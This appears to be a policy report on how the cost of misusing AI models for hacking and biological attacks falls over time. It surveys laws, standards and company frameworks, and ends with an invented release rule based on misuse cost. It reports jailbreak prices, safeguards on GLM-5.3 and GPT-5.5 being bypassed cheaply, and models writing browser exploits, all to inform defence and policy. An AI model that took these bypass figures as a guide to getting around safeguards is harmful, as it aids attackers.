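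A lack of attacks puts only a loose upper limit on the probability of one. If that probability were 1% a year, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing no attacks in 50 years. We therefore can't tell from 50 years without an attack whether the yearly risk is 1% or 0.01%, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. An accurate estimate of the misuse cost wouldn't settle this, because most of the uncertainty is about how many people would try.

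Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, note that estimates for rare catastrophes often give a very broad range instead of a clear line, and they recommend thresholds with a margin of safety. Suppose experts put a model's added harm between $1 million and $50 million a year, with a best guess of $8 million, and the limit is $10 million. A developer that used the best guess would release the model, but one that wanted the whole range below the limit would first have to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

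## How fast do misuse costs fall?

Several forces lower different parts of the cost of misuse at once. Better algorithms and cheaper chips let more developers create a capable model. Fine-tuning and distillation make it cheaper to add abilities, and lower running costs make the harmful task itself cheaper. Shared attack tools and open-weight releases mainly lower the cost of cooperation. Researchers have measured yearly rates for only some of these forces, mostly on harmless tasks.

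### Cheaper training

The training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, according to Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability number for each model. They then assumed that

capability = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is training compute, *k* is the gain from using more of it, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, they compared small and large models from the same generation of Meta's Llama, which share a training recipe. The average over three generations was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

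exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This estimate is very uncertain, mainly because *k* is. Two of the Llama generations imply factors of 4 and 5, but the third implies 20. The full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. The calculation also assumes that small and large training runs become efficient at the same rate, which Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to check.

Other estimates vary just as much. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites a range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The rate may also change if AI systems do more of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulated this feedback with a fixed number of researchers and chips, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The largest source of uncertainty was how fast efficiency improves today.

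Hardly any attackers train a leading model from scratch, so cheaper training helps them indirectly. It lets more companies build capable models, and an attacker needs only one of those companies to release its model with weak safeguards.

### Cheaper chips and cheaper answers

Chips improve much more slowly than algorithms. The computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Combined with a sixfold gain from algorithms, that would cut the cost of training a fixed capability by a factor of about eight each year. Chips may be improving faster at running models, since Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that raw computing speed can greatly understate that improvement.

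For an attacker, the price of running a model usually matters more than the price of training one. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) calculates the cost of running tests of science, mathematics and software engineering at the lowest prices available between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that gave the best value, the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. The paper attributes about threefold a year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper chips and competition between sellers. If the same rate held for hacking, the Windows exploits that Claude Mythos Preview produced for about $2,000 each would cost $200 to $400 each after one year.

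Prices fell fastest for the highest scores. On the science test, the price of achieving a score in the top range fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold in the lowest range. An ability that only the most expensive models have today may therefore become affordable sooner than one would predict from the average decline.

### Fine-tuning, distillation and shared tools

In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) warned early that cheaper fine-tuning would help attackers. One method they described adjusts only about a ten-thousandth as many parameters as ordinary fine-tuning. The saving in computation is much smaller, because every example still has to pass through the whole model. But the method also needs less memory, and combining it with compressed weights cuts memory use about 15-fold, so it can run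 on cheaper hardware. Chan and colleagues also expected people to share costs by pooling distant computers, or by combining models that each person had fine-tuned for a different skill.

Chan and colleagues argued that a group's reasons for an attack don't depend on the price of fine-tuning, so a lower price makes the attack worthwhile for more groups. Cheaper fine-tuning also helps defenders, but Chan and colleagues judged that attackers' costs would still fall overall. Their 2023 warning was about future models, because the models of the time didn't seem useful for the chemical attack they used as an example. Two years later, Wei and colleagues greatly improved a hacking agent for under $36.

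Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can cut training compute by up to about a factor of ten. Nobody seems to have measured how much it saves per year, but a developer can repeat it each time a stronger model appears. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation, so costs may fall faster than sixfold a year for a developer who distills other companies' models.

The cost of misuse drops abruptly when someone shares a working attack tool. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) measured one such drop in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, using GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in August 2026. They had the model attack the Firefox browser using security fixes that its maker, Mozilla, had published but not yet delivered to users. The model compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The whole project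 cost over $100,000, or at least $17,000 per version. Once the set-up was ready, each attack cost only about $1,000, which is roughly what someone who obtained the finished set-up would pay.

A large development budget doesn't guarantee a working tool. Ament and colleagues also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome browser, and none succeeded.

### Open-weight models catch up

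An open-weight release can suddenly lower the cost of misuse, because an attacker no longer has to get past a hosted model's safeguards to use an ability. How long those safeguards can limit misuse of an ability therefore depends on how long open-weight models take to match hosted ones.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged hosted models in general ability by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the hosted model was not significantly better. If the open-weight model had to score higher, the lag would be six months.

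AISI reported in July 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as hosted models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

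In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a longer lag for the newer GLM-5.3. That figure counts back from October, while AISI compares release dates, so the longer lag doesn't mean the gap had widened. GLM-5.3 came out in August and scored between GPT-5.4, from March, and GPT-5.5, from April, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. By AISI's method, the lag would be about four or five months.

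Open models may lag further behind than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open-weight models may work harder to raise their scores on public tests. An attacker's task is unlikely to resemble a public test, so the longer figure may be the better guide. Epoch AI adds that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models. Attackers can't use those models, but defenders may get early access.

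Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but Ament and colleagues also met no refusals from any company that hosted GLM-5.3 for them.

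An attacker also needs hardware to run an open-weight model privately. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Someone who can't afford to rent a cluster of chips may therefore have to wait only a little longer for the same capabilities than someone who can.

### How long until an attacker can afford it?

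Suppose that misuse costs *C* today and becomes cheaper by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years it costs *C*/*g*ᵗ. An attacker with a budget of *B* can afford it once this equals *B*, which happens after

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*g*)

years. If misuse costs $1 million, the attacker has $30,000 and the cost falls sixfold a year, then *t* = ln(33.3) / ln(6) = 3.51 / 1.79, or about two years.

The sixfold rate, however, is for the compute needed to train a model. Nobody has shown that misuse cost falls at the same rate. The next table gives the result for other rates, and for a second misuse that costs $100 million today.

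| Yearly factor | What fell at this rate | Years until $1 million falls to $30,000 | Years until $100 million falls to $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Price of computation on AI chips | 13.4 | 30.9 |
| 3 | Price of running a model, counting only better algorithms | 3.2 | 7.4 |
| 6 | Training compute for a fixed capability, central estimate | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 10 | Price of a fixed benchmark score, upper estimate | 1.5 | 3.5 |
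| 50 | Training compute for a fixed capability, highest estimate | 0.9 | 2.1 |

At the sixfold rate, a misuse that costs a hundred times as much as another becomes affordable only two and a half years later. If a tester overestimates the cost tenfold, the predicted date will be about 15 months too late. The choice of rate matters more than the starting cost, since the wait for the $1 million misuse ranges from under a year to more than 13 years depending on the rate.

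The formula also assumes that every part of the cost falls at the same rate, which is rarely true. Suppose that *V* of today's cost falls by *g* each year while *K*, such as laboratory materials, stays constant. If *K* is less than *B*, the attacker has to wait

*t* = ln(*V* / (*B* − *K*)) / ln(*g*)

years. With $20,000 of constant costs out of the $1 million, the wait at the sixfold rate is 2.6 years instead of 2.0. With $40,000 of constant costs, the attacker can never afford the misuse, however cheap AI becomes. The sixfold rate is therefore a poor guide to biological misuse, where labour and materials cost far more than computation.

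An open-weight release can make the wait much shorter than the formula predicts. If a company spends millions training a model and then gives it away, the attacker doesn't have to wait until training one costs $30,000. In hacking, the wait has recently been well under a year.

### Has anyone tracked misuse cost itself?

Nobody seems to have published multi-year data on what it costs the same kind of attacker to cause the same harm at the same success rate. FAR.AI's dollar prices for jailbreaks come from a single round of tests in July 2026. AISI's comparison of expert hours covers only two systems and two different tasks.

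The closest evidence for falling costs comes from AISI's hacking tests. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, which came out four months later and has similar ability on short tasks, cost $6.12. That 2.5-fold fall would be about 15-fold over a year. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months apart, the cost fell 45-fold, from $12.50 to $0.28. At that pace, costs would fall about 9,000-fold in a year, which is hardly believable. Both comparisons use two companies' prices at one moment, so they don't show a trend. They also leave out harder tasks, on which the cheaper model may fail.

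Other researchers track ability instead of cost. Lyptus Research tested models on 291 hacking tasks and compared their results with the time a person would need, according to The Decoder. Since 2024, the length of tasks that models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months, reaching about three hours with GPT-5.3 Codex. With a budget of ten million tokens instead of two million, the same model managed tasks of 10.5 hours. An attacker with a larger budget can therefore use an ability before small-budget tests detect it. But the doubling time doesn't measure how fast the price of any one attack is falling.

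To produce a useful series of cost estimates, testers would repeat one test every few months, keeping the harm, attacker and success rate the same. They would also have to try new attacks on old models, because an open-weight model from 2025 may be cheaper to misuse today than when it came out, even though its weights haven't changed.

### Using the delay to prepare

The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but once someone has reached a given level of ability, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that policies to prevent misuse have to deal with this falling cost. A terrorist needs only a model that is good enough for the attack, even if better ones exist.

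Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern in running costs. While the price of reaching a fixed score fell, the cost of running the leading models on those tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Misuse therefore gets cheaper each year only for attackers who don't need the newest abilities.

Toner criticises a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from malicious actors by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium each year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with enough soil to extract the uranium from. Controls on any given AI ability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective as achieving it took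 fewer chips.

Toner instead proposes treating the delay between a dangerous ability first appearing in a model and becoming widely available as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society can prepare. Preparing for hacking could mean helping the operators of power grids and other vital systems improve their security, and planning how to recover from a large attack. Against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, watch for outbreaks, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner offers these as sketches and leaves the details to specialists.

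Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new abilities private for some months or years. Better forecasts help too, because defenders can start preparing before the ability exists. Toner would therefore accept temporary limits on access, but not a plan that depends on keeping an ability scarce forever.

The buffer between the release of Mythos Preview and the appearance of GLM-5.3 lasted about four months. In that time, the organisations with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But someone still has to fix each vulnerability and get the fix to users, and the Firefox experiment shows that a published fix can itself help an attacker. Four months is also very little time to replace equipment in a power grid or build vaccine factories.

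Toner concedes that the strategy may fail if AI advances very fast or several dangers arrive together. A new technique could also make already downloaded models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer.

### What can raise the cost

Stronger safeguards raise the cost of misusing a hosted model, and AISI's testers now need hours to get past those on some better-defended models. But stronger safeguards stop helping once an open-weight model of similar ability is cheaper to misuse.

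Filtering the training data can raise the cost of misusing a new open-weight model, but not of one that is already public. The protection may also weaken if other models become able to generate good training data. Chan and colleagues noted in 2023 that researchers disagreed about whether training on model-generated data helped or harmed a model, but OpenAI has since used such data in its attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous.

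Better defences can raise the cost of misuse for every model, including those already released. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep security fixes private until they can deliver them, and that they deliver them sooner. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, but GLM-5.3's fastest successful attack took only 12 hours. Mozilla has also fixed a second flaw that the attacks on the latest versions relied on, so the next attack of this kind should be harder. Screening DNA orders makes materials harder to get, whichever model an attacker uses.

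### Why an open-weight release is permanent

AISI points out that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, add filters or withdraw the model. Recalling downloaded copies is unrealistic. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open-weight models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even a government that ordered everyone to delete a model could not verify that they had. Controlling the hardware would also be difficult, because a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, by Barnett's estimate.

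A developer who wants an open-weight model to stay out of an attacker's reach therefore has to allow for falling costs before the release. To keep misuse above a budget of *B* for *T* years, the cost on the day of release must be at least

*C* = *Bg*ᵀ

To stay beyond the budget of a novice with $30,000 for three years, a model would have to cost about $810,000 to misuse at release if costs fall threefold a year, $6.5 million if they fall sixfold, and $30 million if they fall tenfold. A model that costs $100,000 to misuse at release would pass a test that compares this cost with the novice's present budget, but if costs fall sixfold a year, the novice could afford to misuse it after about eight months.

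## Which laws, standards and release decisions already count an attacker's budget?

To judge whether a misuse cost is high enough, a developer or regulator has to compare it with an attacker's budget. No law in force appears to set such a budget. A vetoed California bill came closest, by making developers responsible for what others could do to a model below a certain cost. The EU's code of practice gives a budget only for people trying to steal a model. Most other standards and policies describe the attacker's skill but don't specify how much money or time the attacker has.

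### SB 1047 and altered copies

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to "covered models", those that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It would have barred a developer from releasing such a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The ban would also have applied if the risk came from a "covered model derivative", which included altered copies.

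Under SB 1047, someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The Future of Life Institute's briefing *SB 1047* (2024) gives the same figures. Below these limits, the original developer was meant to remain responsible. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* describes what an earlier version of the bill meant for anyone building on Meta's Llama 3: "the safety question is Meta's issue and not yours". A developer would therefore have had to work out before release what others could do to the model on a limited budget.

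That budget was larger than $10 million, because a fine-tuner had to pass both the spending limit and the compute limit to take over the responsibility. At an A100 chip's rated speed and $2 an hour, the 3 × 10²⁵ operations in the compute limit cost about $53 million, while $10 million buys about 5.6 × 10²⁴. By comparison, OpenAI assumed a seven-figure budget when it tried to make gpt-oss dangerous before release.

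The bill's wording doesn't quite achieve this. It defines a fine-tuned derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost that "exceeds ten million dollars". "Exceeds" looks like a drafting mistake, since it leaves out cheap fine-tuning, the kind an attacker is most likely to do. The table applies the literal reading and the apparently intended one to three invented cases, priced at the same rate.

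| Fine-tuning of a covered model | Cost | Literal reading | Apparent intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations | $18,000 | Not a derivative | Original developer responsible |
| 2 × 10²⁵ operations | $36 million | Original developer responsible | Original developer responsible |
| 4 × 10²⁵ operations | $71 million | Fine-tuner responsible | Fine-tuner responsible |

Even on the literal reading, developers couldn't have ignored the $18,000 case. Their safety protocol would have had to describe how they tested the risks of "post-training modifications", a term that covers fine-tuning of any size, adding tools and removing safeguards. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an archived copy of the bill, developers would also have had to re-evaluate their safeguards every year, which would have given them a chance to notice when an attack had become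 cheaper.

The bill's limits covered only part of an attacker's budget. The $10 million limit counted computing at cloud market prices, but not spending on data or specialists. For biological misuse, data may cost far more than computing. The bill set no spending limit for changes other than fine-tuning, such as giving the model new tools, so the original developer remained responsible however much somebody else spent.

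The bill described one attacker by resources. It required developers to protect their models against "advanced persistent threats", which it defined as adversaries with "sophisticated levels of expertise and significant resources". But this security duty covered unauthorised access to a model and unsafe changes to copies the developer controlled, and no clause described the person who would misuse a released model.

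The definition of critical harm also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in other public sources. This resembles subtracting the misuse cost from *C*₀, the attacker's cost without the model, but the exclusion depended only on whether the information was available, not on how much time or skill it would take to find and use.

Wei cites the clause on derivatives as a reason to measure how much an attacker can improve a model on a given budget. He adds that the same measurement could matter in negligence cases, because US courts consider whether a risk was foreseeable. A court might more readily call a harmful modification foreseeable if it costs $36 than if it costs $1 million. A low misuse cost could therefore count against a developer in court even where no statute mentions it.

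### New York's distillation clause

When the governor signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, it still covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost "exceeds $5 million", according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The $5 million threshold was not an estimate of what an attacker could afford.

The clause would have exempted somebody who distilled a dangerous model for $200,000. It also didn't make the developer of the larger model responsible for the copy, whereas SB 1047 included such a rule for fine-tuned models.

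The legislature has since removed the clause. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment dropped the distillation clause and a requirement that a frontier model cost more than $100 million in computing. A distilled model will now count as a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations, and distillation makes it much easier to stay below that threshold.

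Both the original and amended versions of New York's RAISE Act assign the heaviest duties based on the developer's finances, not on how much an attacker would have to spend. Those duties originally fell on companies that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. They now fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

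### The EU Code of Practice

In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out voluntary rules on safety and security. Developers can follow them to show that they comply with the EU AI Act's duties on systemic risk, though doing so isn't conclusive proof. The code gives a precise budget for attackers who steal a model, but none for those who misuse it.

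Developers who sign the code must protect unreleased weights against "non-state external threats". The glossary defines these as attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and "up to EUR 1 million" on one operation. These attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the company. The definition specifies money, time and skill, and the three are consistent. At $100 an hour, ten people working full time would cost about $690,000 for four months and just over $1 million for six.

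The rule on safeguards doesn't specify an attacker or a budget. It requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including jailbreaking and tampering attempts, and developers have to allow for how they release the model. But what counts as sufficient depends on the attacker. If the thieves' budget applied here too, it would pay for roughly 10,000 hours of specialist work, more than a thousand times the seven hours that AISI's testers needed for the better-defended system in their comparison. Few if any current safeguards would be likely to withstand that much effort.

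The code's rules on elicitation account for the attacker indirectly. It defines elicitation as technical work to enhance a model so that testers can measure the full range of its likely capabilities. Evaluators must at least match the elicitation that the misuse actors in each risk scenario could realistically achieve. Since developers write the scenarios, they largely decide how capable those actors are. A company can therefore test less thoroughly if its scenarios involve a beginner with a chatbot rather than a well-funded group with its own fine-tuning team.

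The EU's AI Office can check some of these choices. Each developer must send it a report describing how testers elicited the model's abilities and what resources they had. The report must also compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place to its risk when fully elicited, which shows how much the developer is relying on its safeguards. If testers had two weeks and $20,000 but the scenario involves a group with six months and $500,000, the office could object that the test was too weak.

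Developers must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing the model would no longer hold. Examples would be someone publishing a universal jailbreak or a fall in the price of fine-tuning.

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, developers define tiers based on what a model can do. They may add "other suitable metrics", which could include the cost of misuse. They must also leave a safety margin that allows for insufficient elicitation and for people getting around safeguards. The code's list of risk sources includes the "number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors", so developers have to consider attackers' resources but don't have to quantify them.

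The code exempts a model from its security rules if at least one open-weight model is more capable. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But that model may still be better at one dangerous task, so comparing overall ability could exempt a model worth stealing.

### American guidance

The most detailed official guidance on attackers' resources is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), which is voluntary. NIST, the standards agency that published it, says more than 70 experts commented on the first draft. The second draft came out in January 2025, and no final version seems to have followed.

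According to the draft, misuse risk depends on the model's abilities, attackers' "motivations, resources, and constraints", and society's defences. The draft says that training compute and similar measures are useful in some cases but have an uncertain relationship to capabilities and misuse risk. It advises developers assessing a risk to ask whether the model could "decrease the cost" of an attack, and to compare the model with the tools that attackers already have.

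When testing safeguards, developers should compare the testers' "expertise, resources, and time available to those of a relevant threat actor". If the testers have less, developers can compensate by giving them more access to the model or splitting a hard task into parts. Developers should account for any remaining gap when interpreting the result.

Suppose each attempt to find a jailbreak costs $100 and has a 1% chance of success. A team testing the safeguards with $1,000 can make ten attempts and has a 90% chance of finding nothing. An attacker with $10,000 can make 100 attempts and has a 63% chance of finding a jailbreak. The team's failure to find one would be weak evidence that the safeguards can withstand this attacker.

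The draft also recommends that testers look for the lowest level of access that lets them succeed, from using a hosted model to having its weights. This resembles the definition of misuse cost, which is based on the attacker's cheapest route. The draft further recommends considering which ways around the safeguards may become public and how quickly developers could respond.

An appendix on chemical and biological misuse separates states from other attackers and suggests three profiles for the latter:

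- an organised violent group with several members, some funding and possibly access to suitable facilities
- an individual with advanced scientific expertise, such as a PhD in a relevant field
- a lone actor or small group with limited expertise and resources

Developers can then assess each attacker's scientific skill, available time and ability to get materials, which includes money. They can also assess how well the attacker could use a model, for instance by building tools for it, fine-tuning it on private data or getting past its safeguards. These factors cover all four parts of misuse cost, but the profiles contain no amounts. "Some funding" could mean $20,000 or $2 million, and that difference could determine whether the attacker can afford to misuse a given model.

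Adding such amounts calls for caution because, according to the draft, developers may be unable to simulate an attacker's resources, time and specialist knowledge accurately, and a realistic test could be dangerous or unethical. Governments may know more about actual attackers, so the appendix suggests that they give developers suitable profiles. Some of that information would probably have to stay secret, which would make it harder for outsiders to check whether a developer had tested against the right attacker.

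In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The government still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether it specified an attacker's budget.

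### The UK principles and FAR.AI's standard

In February 2025, AISI published voluntary principles for evaluating misuse safeguards. Under them, a developer first states what the safeguards have to achieve, including which attackers and kinds of attack they must withstand. It then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to reassess them after release, and explains why all this is enough. The principles leave the choice of attacker and budget to the developer.

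Clymer and colleagues' safety case defines the attacker as a novice with fixed limits on money and time, so a tester can check whether safeguards hold against such a person. If a developer says only that its safeguards resist "malicious users", no test result could clearly prove the claim wrong, because the developer can always reply that the successful attacker was unusually skilled.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, which Timm and colleagues published in July 2026 with their jailbreak prices, starts from types of jailbreak rather than from an attacker. It lists types that are easy to find in public sources and describes how testers can combine them. A model meets the standard if "no known or readily discoverable instance" of these attacks reliably gets it to give practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

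The standard sets no price below which a jailbreak counts as "readily discoverable". Timm and colleagues write that models should largely resist attacks that people can find by "low-cost automated means", but they don't define "low-cost". By any reasonable reading, a model fails the standard if a jailbreak for it costs $58 to find. It is unclear whether a model also fails if the jailbreak costs $5,000 to find. The requirement that a universal jailbreak work on more than 75% of requests comes from FAR.AI's tests, not the standard's definition.

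Version 1.0 of the standard leaves out adaptive attacks because running them on every combination and request would have cost the testers too much. But an attacker needs only one working jailbreak and may be able to afford an adaptive search. Timm and colleagues plan to include these attacks in a later version.

The minimum is set this way because it is much easier to check whether a developer has used defences that its competitors have already described and deployed than to decide how much protection is enough, which requires a detailed study of attackers. A company that fails has left out protection it could have provided. Passing shows only that the company's model resists this set of attacks, and Timm and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't guarantee security.

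### Company frameworks

Four leading developers have their own frameworks for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. The companies revise these often, and the definitions below come from the 2025 editions. All four frameworks describe an attacker seeking biological or chemical weapons, but none gives the attacker a budget in dollars or hours.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 rates a model "High" in biology or chemistry if it could help novices, meaning people with a basic technical background in a relevant subject. The framework compares that help with the tools available in 2021, before modern chatbots, so the baseline doesn't shift when a competitor releases a model. The next level, "Critical", includes helping an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat. For hacking, the levels depend on what the model can do and how well defended the target is, and don't specify who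 is using the model.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy bases its lower threshold for these weapons on a similar person, someone with a basic technical background such as an undergraduate science degree. Its higher threshold covers substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes that already have expert teams. The policy also lists the attackers from whom Anthropic must protect its weights, including criminal hackers, terrorist groups and corporate spies. Like the EU code, it describes thieves in more detail than it describes people who misuse the model.

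Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework describes attackers by their resources, and its first threshold for these weapons concerns help to those with low to medium resources. Meta's February 2025 framework describes attackers by skill, distinguishing low- and moderately skilled people who might make known weapons of medium impact from highly skilled people who might make more destructive ones. Meta also asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" the harm, so a model that only repeats help available elsewhere may not reach the threshold.

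A trial could make a model look safer than it is if the participants have less training than the attackers described in a company's policy. The 153 participants in the largest public laboratory trial had little laboratory experience, while a novice as OpenAI defines the term, or someone with a science degree, may already know basic techniques. A model that barely helps people with little experience could help those with some training much more, because they ask better questions and notice more mistakes.

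The frameworks also don't specify whose budget counts when one person alters an open-weight model and another uses it. In the gpt-oss test, OpenAI assumed that a machine-learning expert with a seven-figure computing budget would alter the model. But OpenAI defines its High level in terms of help to novices, who could download the altered model once the expert had shared it. The two assumptions are compatible only if the expert pays to remove the safeguards and the novice pays for the rest of the attack. A framework that named only the novice's budget would leave out the expert's contribution.

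Of these release decisions and rules, only the gpt-oss test put even a rough figure on an attacker's budget. OpenAI chose that figure for one release, and its framework doesn't require the same budget for the next.

### Who sets a number and who names an attacker

| Rule or policy | Status | Budget for the attacker | Attacker named |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Indirect: fine-tuning limits of $10 million and 3 × 10²⁵ operations | For security only: well-resourced, expert adversaries |
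| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | None | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | €1 million, for theft only | For theft, about ten professionals; for misuse, the developer chooses |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Voluntary draft | None | Three non-state profiles for chemical and biological misuse |
| White House testing framework | Voluntary | Unpublished as of September 2026 | Unpublished as of September 2026 |
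| AISI's principles | Voluntary | Developer chooses | Developer chooses |
| FAR.AI's Minimal Standard | Voluntary | None | None; lists types of attack |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Company policy | None; seven figures in the gpt-oss test | Novices with a basic technical background; experts at the higher level |
| Anthropic's policy (2025) | Company policy | None | People with a basic technical background; moderately resourced states |
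| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Company policy | None | Attackers with low to medium resources |
| Meta's framework (2025) | Company policy | None | Low- and moderately skilled people; highly skilled people for worse weapons |

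## How would a rule based on misuse cost work, and what would it miss?

The rule below and its figures are invented. A regulator would compare the cost of misusing a model with a particular attacker's budget, and the result would determine how the developer may release the model.

### An illustrative rule

| Element | Choice in this illustration |
|---|---|
| Harms | Taking over a small company's network; producing a known biological agent (testers use simulations and harmless stand-ins) |
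| Attacker | A novice with basic technical training, six months and $30,000, counting time as money |
| Success rate | 10% |
| Minimum cost | $60,000 at the end of the protected period, twice the attacker's budget in case testers missed a cheaper route |
| Protected period | Six months for a hosted model, two years for an open-weight one |
| Margin for falling costs | Sixfold a year for everything AI can make cheaper, nothing for premises and materials |
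| Testing budget | $150,000 and six weeks for hosted access; $2.2 million and four months for open release |
| Testers | Two teams that the regulator chooses, and pays from fees on developers |
| Retests | Hosted models every six months, and whenever a cheaper route becomes public |
| Result | Open release if the model passes the two-year test; hosted access only if it passes just the six-month test; otherwise delay |

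Both harms would cost the novice more than $60,000 without AI. That baseline stays the same whatever other developers release.

Let *K* again be the part of the cost that stays constant and *V* the part that falls by a factor of *g* each year. A model passes for a period of *T* years when

*K* + *V*/*g*ᵀ ≥ 2*B*

where *B* is the attacker's budget. If *K* is zero, *V* must be at least $147,000 today for a hosted model and $2.16 million for an open-weight one. The testing budgets roughly match these amounts, because a team with $20,000 can't try a route that costs $100,000.

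The next table shows the rule applied to three invented models, with *K* set at $5,000 for the network attack and $20,000 for the biological one. If testers use up their budget without finding a route, they record *V* as more than that budget.

| Model | Hacking: *V* today | Hacking: projected cost | Biology: *V* today | Biology: projected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large hosted model, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $4,000 | $6,630 | over $150,000 | over $81,200 | Delay |
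| The same model with stronger safeguards | over $150,000 | over $66,200 | over $150,000 | over $81,200 | Hosted access |
| Small distilled open-weight model, 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $9,000 | $5,250 | $900,000 | $45,000 | No open release |
| Large open-weight model trained on filtered data, 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $6,000 | $5,170 | over $2.2 million | over $81,100 | No open release |

The large hosted model fails at first because the testers quickly find a jailbreak for hacking. Its developer can strengthen the safeguards and try again, or release the model now but limit hacking tasks to vetted customers. Real hosted models would probably have failed in 2026 too, since AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards took only about $600 of expert time.

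The small distilled model fails on both hacking and biology. It learned to hack from a stronger model, and anyone can remove its refusals for almost nothing. It has too little biology knowledge to help a novice today, but $900,000 of work would add enough, and the rule assumes that the same work will cost $25,000 in two years. The filtered model passes on biology because the testers spent their whole budget without restoring the missing knowledge. It still fails overall because the filtering did not address hacking.

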